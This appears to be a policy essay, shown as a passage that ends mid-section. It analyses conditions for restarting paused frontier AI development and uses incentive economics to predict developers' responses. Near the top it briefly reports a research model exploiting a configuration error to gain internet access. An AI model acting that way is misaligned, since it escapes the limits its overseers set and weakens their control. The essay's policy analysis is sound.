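# How Achievable and Aspirational Conditions for Resuming AI Development Change Developers' Behavior

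## What must be true before a paused AI developer may restart

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to training the most capable general-purpose AI models, and sometimes to releasing them. A company can pause on its own, several companies can agree to pause together, or a government or treaty body can order them to. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, made an early call for a pause in March 2023. It wanted developers to stop training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed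 on October 1 with tighter security.

A six-month pause ends on a set date, so a developer only has to wait. Other proposals instead set an exit condition, something that must be true before paused AI development may restart. This gives the developer a reason to act, because its conduct during the pause can bring the restart closer or delay it. The conduct that benefits the developer depends on the condition and on the gatekeeper, meaning whoever decides whether developers have met it.

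Suppose a regulator tells a paused developer that it may resume once it has secured its models against theft, monitors what they do and limits who can use them. These safeguards, which limit the harm a model can do, may be slow and expensive to put in place, but engineers know how to do it. This exit condition is an achievable criterion because developers have a known route to meeting it within a foreseeable time. Now suppose the regulator instead says that the developer may resume when alignment is solved, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody can yet describe a route to achieving this in much more capable systems, or say when it will be done, so the condition is an aspirational criterion. A treaty could still enforce an aspirational criterion with sanctions, even though "aspirational" often means non-binding in everyday policy language.

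Achievable criteria tend to concern safeguards, and aspirational criteria tend to concern alignment, but there are exceptions. For example, security that can keep out a determined nation state is a safeguard, but it may be unachievable for a long time.

### Three published conditions

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that starts from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone build a biological weapon. It has five steps:

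1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for these capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
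5. Everyone resumes only after reaching certain "safety thresholds".

Alaga and Schuett call the thresholds for stopping and restarting "two sides of the same coin", but they suggest setting the restart bar higher. A model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed. They put no values on either threshold, and they expect the gatekeeper to need discretion to weigh technical, social and organizational factors case by case. Whoever sets the restart threshold therefore decides whether it is achievable. It looks achievable in ordinary cases, since further training and tighter access are familiar work. But Alaga and Schuett also allow that existing techniques may not be enough to make a failed model safe, and that some failures might call for a paradigm shift. For a developer in that position, the same rule would be aspirational.

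PauseAI, a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". PauseAI (2025) kept that wording in the February 2025 version, but defined the systems to be covered by a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rather than by comparison with GPT-4's capability. The group also dropped its demand that every UN member state sign the treaty, and called for a faster treaty-making process that involves the US and China and that no single country can veto. In both versions, PauseAI would permit training only where safety "can be guaranteed". It also concedes in both that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such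 systems to be trained.

The better-known phrase "provably safe" comes from a companion page, PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It says that development should resume when building provably safe AI becomes possible, and that nobody should unpause before there is "broad consensus" that we know how to do it safely. More recent wordings no longer mention proof. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", and *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post by da Rui and Fournes about the group's strategy, says "until or unless we know how to keep them safe and under control".

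These formulas have similar aims but set very different standards. A competent outsider can check a proof. A consensus depends on what people believe, so it could form on evidence well short of proof, or fail to form despite very good evidence. "We know how" falls somewhere between the two and leaves "we" undefined. A developer trying to meet PauseAI's condition would need to know which standard applied. No one currently knows how to meet any of them, so all are aspirational criteria. As a narrower exception, PauseAI would allow approval of particular training runs whose safety developers can assure, so that researchers can keep learning from larger systems.

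The group names a condition for resuming because it takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could harden into a permanent taboo. It argues that stating clearly when development may resume guards against this. But a condition that no one knows how to meet may not prevent such a taboo.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public "buy-in". To meet the first condition, scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build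 superintelligence safely, which is a forecast about the conduct of companies and states as well as a judgment about technique. The second condition is not technical, so a developer could pursue it through advertising without doing any laboratory work.

The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that the same two conditions appeared in March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026) describes as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A permanent ban has no exit condition, so a developer who wants it to end can only work for repeal.

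### Four features that people run together

It helps to ask four separate questions about any condition for restarting: whether developers can meet it, how specific it is, who judges it, and whether it binds one developer or all of them. People who argue about these conditions often confuse "achievable" with "specific", or "aspirational" with "strict".

A condition can be precise and still be unachievable, as the safety case shows. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long relied on safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is among current efforts to work out what they should look like for frontier AI. The developer writes the case, a third party ideally reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and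 colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a case: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

In a sketch meant only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This threshold is very specific, but confirming from a clean record that a system falls below it would take about 30 million years. If these events arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year with 95% confidence requires that chance to fall to 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ, or about 3 × 10⁷ years.

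The case must therefore rest on argument. For a weak model, the developer can argue that the model cannot cause harm on that scale. Once a model can, the developer has to show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use this capability. Buhl and colleagues say that we do not yet know how to assure the safety of such systems reliably, so as an exit condition for very capable models, their number would be aspirational despite its precision.

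A restart condition can also sound ambitious but be easy to declare met. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", in a statement carried by Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The statement specified no test, amount of evidence or outside reviewer, so OpenAI could have declared the condition met after a single encouraging evaluation, though this is no evidence that it did. OpenAI's standing policy is also somewhat loose. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". That update tightened the account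 of what counts as sufficient, but OpenAI still decides whether its safeguards qualify.

Who decides whether a condition has been met can matter as much as how the condition is worded. Alaga and Schuett consider four arrangements: each developer decides for itself when to resume, the developers decide jointly, a shared auditor decides, or a regulator decides on an auditor's advice. They object to the first because a developer can run its tests, intentionally or not, in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold. They tie this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A joint decision by competitors may raise antitrust problems. They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and politically possible, though they doubt that companies would give one organization so much power over billions of dollars of revenue.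 *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that public AI safety institutes decide when capabilities come too close to loss of control, and that signatory states then halt unsafe training. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who decides, and it is not obvious who would certify a scientific consensus.

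The last feature is scope, or how many developers pause. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals for as long as the pause lasts, whatever the exit condition. When all of them pause, each still loses revenue but roughly keeps its place. Even then, Alaga and Schuett expect that developers whose models passed will want to restart before the one whose model failed, and they note that a lagging company might welcome the chance to catch up.

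| Condition | Known route to meeting it | Specificity | Gatekeeper | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety thresholds (Alaga and Schuett) | Depends on the threshold chosen | Tests required, values left open | Developers, auditor or regulator | All participating developers |
| "Until we know how" (PauseAI) | None | Low | International agency | All countries, by treaty |
| Consensus and buy-in (Future of Life Institute) | None for consensus; persuasion for buy-in | Low | Not named | Everyone |
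| Risk below 10⁻⁷ a year, if used as an exit condition (Buhl and colleagues) | None for very capable models | High | Board or regulator, after review | Developer of the system |
| "More evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security) | Further testing | Low | OpenAI | OpenAI |

PauseAI's proposal precisely defines which models the pause covers, with limits of 10¹² parameters and 10²⁵ training operations, but gives almost no measurable conditions for ending the pause.

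### What scaling policies can and cannot tell us

No frontier developer has spent years under an industry-wide pause, so there is little direct evidence. The closest substitute is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a document in which a developer publishes the safeguards it says must be in place at each level of model capability. RSP is Anthropic's name, and other companies have similar documents under other titles. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, compares twelve of them.

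Typically, the developer describes a capability that would be dangerous, such as significantly helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons. It tests its models for that capability during training and before release. As a model approaches that capability, the developer puts stronger security and use restrictions in place. If these protections are not ready in time, it holds back the release or stops development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies and for halting deployment in nine.

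Anthropic calls its tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is in force, but the company never fully specified the higher tiers. Its record is relevant to comparing achievable and aspirational criteria because it had both a near target and a distant one under the same policy.

"Do not continue until these safeguards are in place" has the same form as "do not resume until these safeguards are in place". Both require a developer that wants to go ahead to meet a condition first. We can reasonably expect developers to respond to both in some of the same ways, by working on the safeguards they know how to put in place and pushing to change the wording of those they don't.

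But a developer under an RSP is still selling its current models and training the next one, and it would face the consequences of not having a required safeguard only later, if at all. A paused developer is already suffering losses, so it would probably work faster to meet an achievable criterion and fight harder against an aspirational one, though we can't tell from the record of RSPs by how much.

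Under an RSP, a developer also continues by default unless someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold, so the temptation is to overlook dangers. A paused developer remains paused until someone finds that it has done enough, which makes it tempting to overstate the protections in place. It may also have only its old models to study for signs of misalignment, unless the gatekeeper allows exceptions, while a developer that keeps training can study each new model.

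A company writes its own RSP and can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done since METR examined version 2.2. A company that pauses voluntarily can also rewrite its own condition for restarting, so lessons from RSPs should apply best to voluntary pauses. They apply less well to a pause under a law or treaty, where a developer that dislikes the condition has to persuade someone else to change it.

### The responses to compare

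A developer that wants to restart can try to satisfy the condition by investing in safeguards or in alignment research, which is slower and less certain to succeed. It may also tick boxes, meeting the letter of a requirement without providing the safety it was meant to secure. For example, a company might train a model to pass one known set of tests but learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

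A developer can also influence the people who set and judge the condition. Lobbying does this openly, and PauseAI expects spending on it to grow the longer a pause takes to arrive. Distorted risk assessment is harder to see and can happen without anyone lying. A developer's staff, or an auditor that depends on its fees, come to judge a danger smaller or a safeguard stronger than the evidence warrants, because the honest answer would be so expensive.

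The developer can also try to escape the rule by relocating or defecting. Relocating means moving the work to a country the pause does not cover, if there is one. Defecting means continuing or restarting in breach of the pause, openly or in secret. PauseAI lists underground development among the ways its own proposal could fail, and relies on tracking AI chips and on the difficulty of hiding large data centres to prevent it. Both would make defection harder without reducing the temptation to defect, which presumably grows with the length of the wait.

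## What incentive theory predicts under each kind of condition

A company that wants to end a pause can spend money on safety work, on lobbying, or on moving somewhere the pause does not cover. We can expect it to choose whichever does most to get it training again. A small model shows how that choice depends on the exit condition, and why the same company might hire security engineers under one condition and lobbyists under another.

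### What a paused company buys

Suppose a company gains V if it is allowed to resume development. It can spend money on safety work, lobbying or leaving, and each unit of these costs c. A unit that raises the company's chance of resuming by Δp is worth V × Δp. The company buys whichever option has the largest Δp, provided that V × Δp is more than c.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose V is $1,000 million and a unit of anything costs $10 million. A unit is then worth buying only if it raises the chance of resuming by more than 1 percentage point.

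Under an achievable criterion, such as securing models against theft, a unit of safety work might add 5 points, worth $50 million, while a unit of lobbying might add 2 points, worth $20 million. Both are worth more than they cost, but safety work has the higher return.

Under an aspirational criterion, such as solving alignment, a unit of safety work might add only 0.2 points. That is worth $2 million, and the company would lose $8 million on every unit. Lobbying still adds 2 points, so the company lobbies.

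If the gatekeeper is almost impossible to persuade, lobbying might add only 0.1 points, worth $1 million. Neither lobbying nor research is then worth its cost, so the company waits. Research becomes worthwhile only if something else changes. For example, if V is ten times larger, 0.2 points is worth $20 million and the company does the research, while lobbying only just covers its cost.

| Condition and gatekeeper | V | Value of a unit of safety work | Value of a unit of lobbying | What the company does |
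|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable | $1,000m | $50m | $20m | Safety work |
| Aspirational, gatekeeper open to persuasion | $1,000m | $2m | $20m | Lobbying |
| Aspirational, gatekeeper immovable | $1,000m | $2m | $1m | Neither |
| Aspirational, gatekeeper immovable, larger prize | $10,000m | $20m | $10m | Research |

A firm gatekeeper can stop the lobbying, but the company will do research only if the prize is large or someone shares the cost. If a government paid $9 million towards each unit of research, the company would pay $1 million for something worth $2 million, even at the smaller prize. A large prize alone would not stop the lobbying. If V were $10,000 million and the gatekeeper were open to persuasion, a unit of lobbying would be worth $200 million to the company, compared with $20 million for a unit of research.

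The table assumes that moving abroad achieves nothing. If a unit spent on moving added 1.5 points, worth $15 million, the company would still prefer lobbying as long as lobbying worked. If lobbying could no longer sway the gatekeeper, the company would leave. A government that resists lobbying may therefore lose the developer without getting any alignment research, unless the pause covers the places the developer could move to.

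An achievable criterion doesn't guarantee safety work either. If the safeguards took so many resources that a unit put into them added only 1.5 points, lobbying would be the better choice, even if engineers knew exactly how to build them. In the model, the choice depends on how safety work compares with the alternatives, and knowing how to meet the criterion only makes safety work likely to compare well.

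These results assume that each unit of an activity adds as much as the one before, so the company puts all its money into one activity. A real company would probably split its money as each activity became less productive. The results also assume that the company cares only about resuming. If a unit of alignment research also made the products it was still selling worth $9 million more to the company, that unit would be worth $11 million and would pay for itself under any gatekeeper, though lobbying would still return more if the gatekeeper could be persuaded. Finally, the choice depends on the company's own estimate of Δp, so executives who thought they were close to solving alignment would fund research that more pessimistic executives would not.

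The model also leaves out the option of buying later, which Glazer and Lave studied for pollution controls in *Regulation by Prices and by Command* (1995). In their example, a device costs $1,000 and cuts a firm's emissions by 1,000 units. With a tax of $1 per unit, the device would save the firm as much as it costs, but the firm may still wait in case the device gets cheaper. They also consider a government that expects its successor to abolish its policy, which gives firms another reason to delay an investment they cannot reverse. A paused developer could have both reasons to wait, since academic researchers might make alignment easier and the next government might lift the pause.

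### When one company's solution frees its rivals

A company that secures its own models has not secured anyone else's, so a gatekeeper can let it restart alone. But if one company solves alignment and publishes the solution, every developer may be able to resume. The company will then have paid for research that also lets its rivals restart.

If the $10,000 million prize that made research worthwhile is split equally among five companies, each gains $2,000 million from resuming. A unit of research still costs $10 million and adds 0.2 points, but all five now benefit from it. It is worth $20 million to the group and only $4 million to the company that pays for it. The result is a free-rider problem, in which no company does the research because each counts only its own share of the gain, even though the research would leave the five better off as a group.

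The companies could solve this problem by sharing the cost of the research. If each paid $2 million per unit, each would get $4 million in return. They would have to agree on who pays and who does the work, and competition law might complicate the agreement. A government could instead charge them all a fee and use the money to fund the research.

Lobbying against a shared condition also invites free-riding, since a weaker condition frees every company. But if a unit of lobbying adds 2 points, it is worth $40 million to the company that pays for it, so that company will lobby even though it ignores the four-fifths of the gain that goes to others. Free-riding tends to stop alignment research first because research was already closer to not being worth its cost.

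A developer that restarts alone can also win customers while its rivals wait, which makes V larger for whoever finishes first. A developer whose work allows everyone to restart gets no such head start. It might recover some of the gain by keeping its method secret or selling licences, but a gatekeeper who wants outsiders to check the method or every developer to use it has reason to require publication.

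Biais and Landier (2025), in *Emission caps and investment in green technologies*, find a similar incentive to wait in a model of climate policy. When some firms invest in a green technology, it becomes cheaper for others to adopt later, so for a given government policy, a firm has more reason to delay if it expects many others to invest. Because this result depends on knowledge spreading between firms, it should apply strongly to published alignment research and weakly to work that each company has to do for itself, such as guarding a data centre.

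### Passing the test without the safety

In the achievable case, each unit of safety work adds 5 percentage points to a company's chance of resuming. A company that starts with no chance can guarantee that it resumes by buying 20 units for $200 million. A twenty-first unit wouldn't improve its chance, so the company doesn't buy it, even if it would make the model much safer.

A company that is unsure how strictly the gatekeeper will judge may provide slightly more safety than the criterion requires, as a margin. Otherwise, the amount of safety depends on how much the gatekeeper requires. Requiring more produces more safety, until no one knows how to meet the next requirement and the criterion becomes aspirational.

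This assumes that the gatekeeper can measure what it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when only part of what matters is measurable. Their example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics worried that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and concentrate on the basic skills the tests measured.

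In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a wage that rises with measured results. Suppose two tasks compete for the same time, so the worker's cost depends only on total effort, C(t₁ + t₂). Let α₁ and α₂ be the rewards for a little more effort on each. The worker will do both tasks only if they are equally rewarding, so α₁ = α₂. But if nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero. An employer who wants the worker to do both must therefore set α₁ to zero too, and pay a fixed wage.

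Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not their attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some attention to detail. If the homeowner pays any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all their effort into that and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how they divide it, so they follow the homeowner's instructions. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

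An exit condition can encourage box-ticking because it offers a very large reward, V, for whatever the gatekeeper measures. Suppose a developer can train its model to pass a published set of tests or study how the model behaves in situations the tests don't cover. Each unit of effort adds 5 percentage points to its chance of meeting the condition if spent on training for the tests, but only 0.5 if spent on the study. If V is $1,000 million, a unit of effort is worth $50 million in training and $5 million in study, so the developer trains for the tests. A larger V would make that training more profitable but no safer.

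The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. In the general version of the model, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward falls. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task *more* strongly.

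Some safeguards probably fit the second case. A developer that has to keep out skilled attackers who choose their own methods will find it hard to prepare for the test without improving its security. Tests of alignment are more worrying, because a developer may be able to train a model to pass them without making it more aligned.

A pause with a set end date is the closest equivalent to a fixed wage, since the developer restarts on that date whatever its test scores. This removes the reason to train for the tests. But the theory relies on the worker being willing to do some useful work without a bonus. That may be true of a company's safety researchers, but the company could just as easily spend the pause preparing its next large training run.

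Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two other remedies that could help during a pause. An employer can encourage a task by making competing activities less rewarding, and they find that restrictions on outside activities should be tightest where the main work is hardest to measure. By the same logic, a gatekeeper who can't measure progress on alignment could forbid paused developers to work on making models more capable, so that their researchers have fewer competing tasks. An employer can also give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong bonuses only for the first. For example, developers could earn permission to resume by building safeguards, while laboratories on fixed public budgets study alignment.

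### Hiding what is possible

Once developers have met a bar, a gatekeeper may conclude that it was too low. The developers can see this coming.

Economists first noticed the problem in Soviet factories. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* explains that when a factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised the target for later years, so its manager had less reason to do well now. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models an enterprise that weighs today's reward for good performance against higher future targets. Suppose a manager earns $10 for each unit above target, and an extra unit this year raises every later target by half a unit. The manager gains $10 now and loses $5 in every later year, so, ignoring interest, a manager who expects to stay more than two years beyond this one loses money by producing the extra unit.

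Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, compare the effect to the situation of prisoners of war. Prisoners who work hard at first show the camp authorities how much they can do, and the authorities may then give them more work.

A paused developer could be in a similar position. Suppose it can meet the bar for $200 million with familiar methods, and its engineers then find a way to do it for $100 million. If the gatekeeper hears of this and adds a requirement that costs another $150 million, the developer pays $250 million in all. It would do better to keep quiet and pay $200 million. The public then gets weaker safeguards than the developer could have provided, and other developers don't learn the cheaper method.

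This result follows from three assumptions: the developer knows more than the gatekeeper about what is possible, the gatekeeper can raise the bar after seeing what developers achieve, and the developer will still be subject to the gatekeeper when it does. A gatekeeper that could bind itself to a published bar would remove the problem, but it could no longer correct a bar that turned out to be dangerously low. As a compromise, the gatekeeper could let developers restart under the bar they worked towards and apply any higher bar only to later, more capable models. The incentive to hide would then be weaker but would remain, because the developer's next model would face the higher bar.

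The danger is greater once the developer has spent the money. In *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, Blackmon and Zeckhauser study regulated utilities that have made investments they cannot reverse. A regulator can then exploit them, for instance by refusing to let them earn the money back. Blackmon and Zeckhauser conclude that even a regulator who cares only about consumers does better by committing to repay investors, presumably because investors would otherwise stay away. A developer that has built an expensive secure data centre to satisfy a gatekeeper is vulnerable in the same way, since it cannot recover the money if the gatekeeper asks for something else.

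Vague conditions make this worse. A gatekeeper has to raise a numerical threshold openly, but it can raise the standard for "until we know how" without changing the wording. A developer that makes real progress on alignment might reasonably fear that the experts will respond by naming the next unsolved problem.

Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labour market, but adding competition almost eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This result applies only partly to a pause, because a developer under a worldwide pause has only one gatekeeper and can't switch to another the way a worker can change employers. Rivalry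 might still help if developers restart separately, because a company that hides what it can do may see a rival restart first.

### Refusing to prepare

Developers might also try to make the pause too costly to keep. Gersbach and Glazer point out in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1999) that many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of complying. A firm can therefore create what economists call a hold-up problem by refusing to invest, so that enforcing the rule becomes too expensive and the regulator has to drop it.

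Suppose five developers are paused, and the public loses $2 billion for each one that stays paused. The gatekeeper expects the required safeguards to prevent $6 billion of harm. If four developers prepare and one refuses, keeping that one paused costs $2 billion, so the gatekeeper insists on the safeguards. The developer that refused has given up a restart worth $1 billion to save the $200 million cost of preparing. If all five refuse, keeping them paused costs $10 billion, so the gatekeeper lets them restart without the safeguards.

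So each developer should prepare if it expects the others to prepare. If it expects them to refuse, preparing would waste $200 million, because the public would still be losing $8 billion from the other four developers and the gatekeeper would lift the pause anyway. The companies can all end up refusing without a secret agreement, because each expects the others to refuse.

Biais and Landier find a related pair of outcomes in a model where firms decide whether to invest in green technology and then the government decides whether to cap emissions. If firms expect a cap, they invest heavily, which makes the technology cheaper for everyone, so the government is willing to impose the cap. If they expect no cap, few invest, the technology stays expensive and the government doesn't impose one. Under some conditions, either outcome is possible with the same technology and government. They also find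 that a large investment fund can lead firms to invest if it controls enough of them. A few very large AI developers, or their biggest investors, might be able to do the same.

Under an achievable criterion, developers are unprepared only if they choose not to prepare. Under an aspirational one, they may all be unprepared however hard they try, so the gatekeeper faces the full $10 billion cost from the start. In this example, the gatekeeper will keep the pause only if it expects a restart to do more than $10 billion of harm.

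Supporters of a long pause can reply that it will, and that the harm depends on how prepared the developers are. Suppose each unprepared developer that restarts adds $3 billion of expected harm, while keeping it paused costs the public $2 billion. The gatekeeper should then hold firm however many developers refuse. Similarly, Biais and Landier find that when the damage from emissions rises steeply as they accumulate, low investment by firms makes the government *more* willing to impose a cap. Hold-up therefore works only against a gatekeeper who thinks giving in does less harm than holding out, so developers have a strong reason to argue that the danger is small.

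Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax alone may not solve the hold-up problem, but that tradeable permits can, even if no firm ever trades one. Part of the reason may be that a firm that refuses to invest can no longer expect the government to drop the whole rule, and would have to buy permits from firms that did invest. Biais and Landier note that this result assumes the government can commit to a fixed number of permits. A rough equivalent for AI would be a limited number of licences for large training runs, which the gatekeeper gives to developers that have met the condition. Under an aspirational condition, no developer would qualify, so there would be no licences to compete for.

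*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) explores using taxes to fund subsidies as a way to solve the hold-up problem. During a pause, a charge on developers that had not installed safeguards could help fund subsidies for those that had.

### When the gatekeeper cannot tell "can't" from "won't"

The gatekeeper in the hold-up example knows what the developers could have done, but with alignment it probably wouldn't. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) studied this situation in the car industry, where US rules such as the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments demanded emissions cuts that existing technology could not deliver. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes Yao's model as having a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry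 could achieve. In the model, an industry that decides jointly how much to invest has an incentive to invest too little.

It is easy to see how this could work during a pause. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that developers could solve some alignment problem within five years. If it is solvable and they try hard, they have an 80% chance of success. Five years pass without a solution. If the gatekeeper believes that the developers tried hard, it should now put the chance that the problem was solvable at

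(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

and it may well decide that the condition was unreasonable. If it knew that they had barely tried, it would have learned almost nothing and should still say 50%. By investing little and appearing to invest a lot, the developers can make a hard condition look impossible.

A gatekeeper that suspects this will give less weight to the failure, but will still be unsure. It could ask to see research budgets, staff numbers and failed experiments, or pay an independent laboratory to work on the same problem. The trick is less useful under an achievable criterion, because outsiders have a better idea of how long the work should take.

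Yao's result also depends on the companies deciding together. Puller's own model has several competing firms. The regulator announces a standard, the firms decide how much to innovate, the regulator revises the standard in response, and then the firms compete for customers. Everyone knows all the costs, but the regulator can't commit to its first standard. A single firm would innovate less to keep the standard low, which lowers welfare. When there are several firms, a firm has a reason to innovate more, because if it can meet a strict standard cheaply and its rivals can't, it benefits when the regulator tightens the rules. Puller finds that a regulator who can't commit may even get more clean technology than one who can.

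His example is the appliance maker Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. Grey, in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, models the same strategy, in which a polluting firm invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict protection to take market share from its rivals. So developers won't necessarily lobby to weaken the exit condition during a pause. A developer with excellent security might lobby for a security requirement that only it can meet.

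This form of rivalry requires that at least one developer can meet the criterion before the others, and that the gatekeeper lets developers restart separately. Both can easily be true when the criterion is achievable. An aspirational criterion gives no developer an advantage to exploit, at least until one comes close to a solution it can keep to itself.

Rivalry may also explain a result reported in *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020). In a model from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and in Hong Kong, a regulator can do more to encourage new green technology by considering how many firms can meet a stricter standard than by ignoring that number, even though one might expect this practice to encourage all of them to fall behind. In the model, a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms can meet it. A firm that develops the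 technology therefore makes the rule more likely to bind its rivals too, which benefits the firm if it wants to raise their costs.

### A gatekeeper that developers believe

A developer deciding whether to invest has to guess what the gatekeeper will do years later. The developer has reason to fail if it expects the gatekeeper to relax the conditions after a failure, and reason to hide a success if it expects the gatekeeper to tighten them in response. To be credible, the gatekeeper has to persuade developers that it will do neither.

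Biais and Landier offer some evidence that such beliefs matter. The 1997 Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases took a long time to ratify, and they argue that firms doubted governments would act and so invested little. Governments ratified the 2015 Paris agreement within about a year. Biais and Landier cite a study by Ramadorai and Zeni in which firms steadily lowered their expectations of climate regulation between 2011 and 2015, then raised them in 2016 and sharply increased their efforts to cut emissions over the following year. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the pattern is what we would expect if firms invest when they believe a rule is coming.

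The same paper gives a less encouraging example. The European Commission announced a ban on new combustion-engine cars from 2035, but few manufacturers invested enough to prepare for it. This made the ban very expensive to carry out, and the European Union is now weakening it.

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné explain why the timing of a rule is hard to get right. If the government waits until industry is ready, firms have a reason to delay preparing. If it sets a fixed date, a government that cares about its industry will want to postpone the date when firms are unprepared. An exit condition based on readiness avoids part of this problem, because delay costs a paused developer money. But the government will still be tempted to relax the condition if the delay begins to hurt the economy.

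In their own model, the government may impose the strict rule by surprise in each period, with a probability just high enough to make the firm work on a cleaner technology. The threat weakens as the firm makes progress. Because the government does what suits it at every stage, the firm has no reason to think the threat is a bluff.

In the model, threats stop working when research costs too much. Let k be the cost of a round of research, q the chance that it succeeds, u* the firm's gain from success, and u̲ its loss (a negative number) if the government regulates first. Ignoring the discount for delay, the firm does the research without any threat if k is at most q × u*, which is almost the same test as V × Δp > c. A threat can help if k is between q × u* and q × (u* − u̲). If k is higher, no threat is large enough, and the firm does nothing.

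A pause already imposes the strict rule, so the equivalent threat would be something worse, such as turning a temporary pause into a permanent ban with heavy fines. With the earlier numbers, a round of alignment research costs $10 million and has a 0.2% chance of gaining the company $1,000 million. For a threat to make this research worthwhile, u* − u̲ would have to exceed $5,000 million, so failure would have to cost the company over $4,000 million on top of the $1,000 million it loses by not restarting. Few governments would threaten to fine a company that much for failing to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and developers might not believe the threat if a government made it.

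Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné also find that the firm becomes more likely to develop the technology as the government becomes more eager to regulate immediately, and less likely as the government cares more about having a successful domestic technology. They write that governments that worry too openly about competitiveness are "taken hostage". During an AI pause, a government that kept saying it must not fall behind other countries would be telling its developers that they might not need to meet the condition.

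## The case for halting until alignment is solved, and how it answers the incentive problem

People who want a long halt can accept that developers work harder towards conditions they know how to meet, and still think such conditions are a mistake. Their main concern is whether a restart would be safe. If the safeguards a company can build in two years would not contain a superintelligent system, a company that builds them on schedule would be allowed to do something catastrophic.

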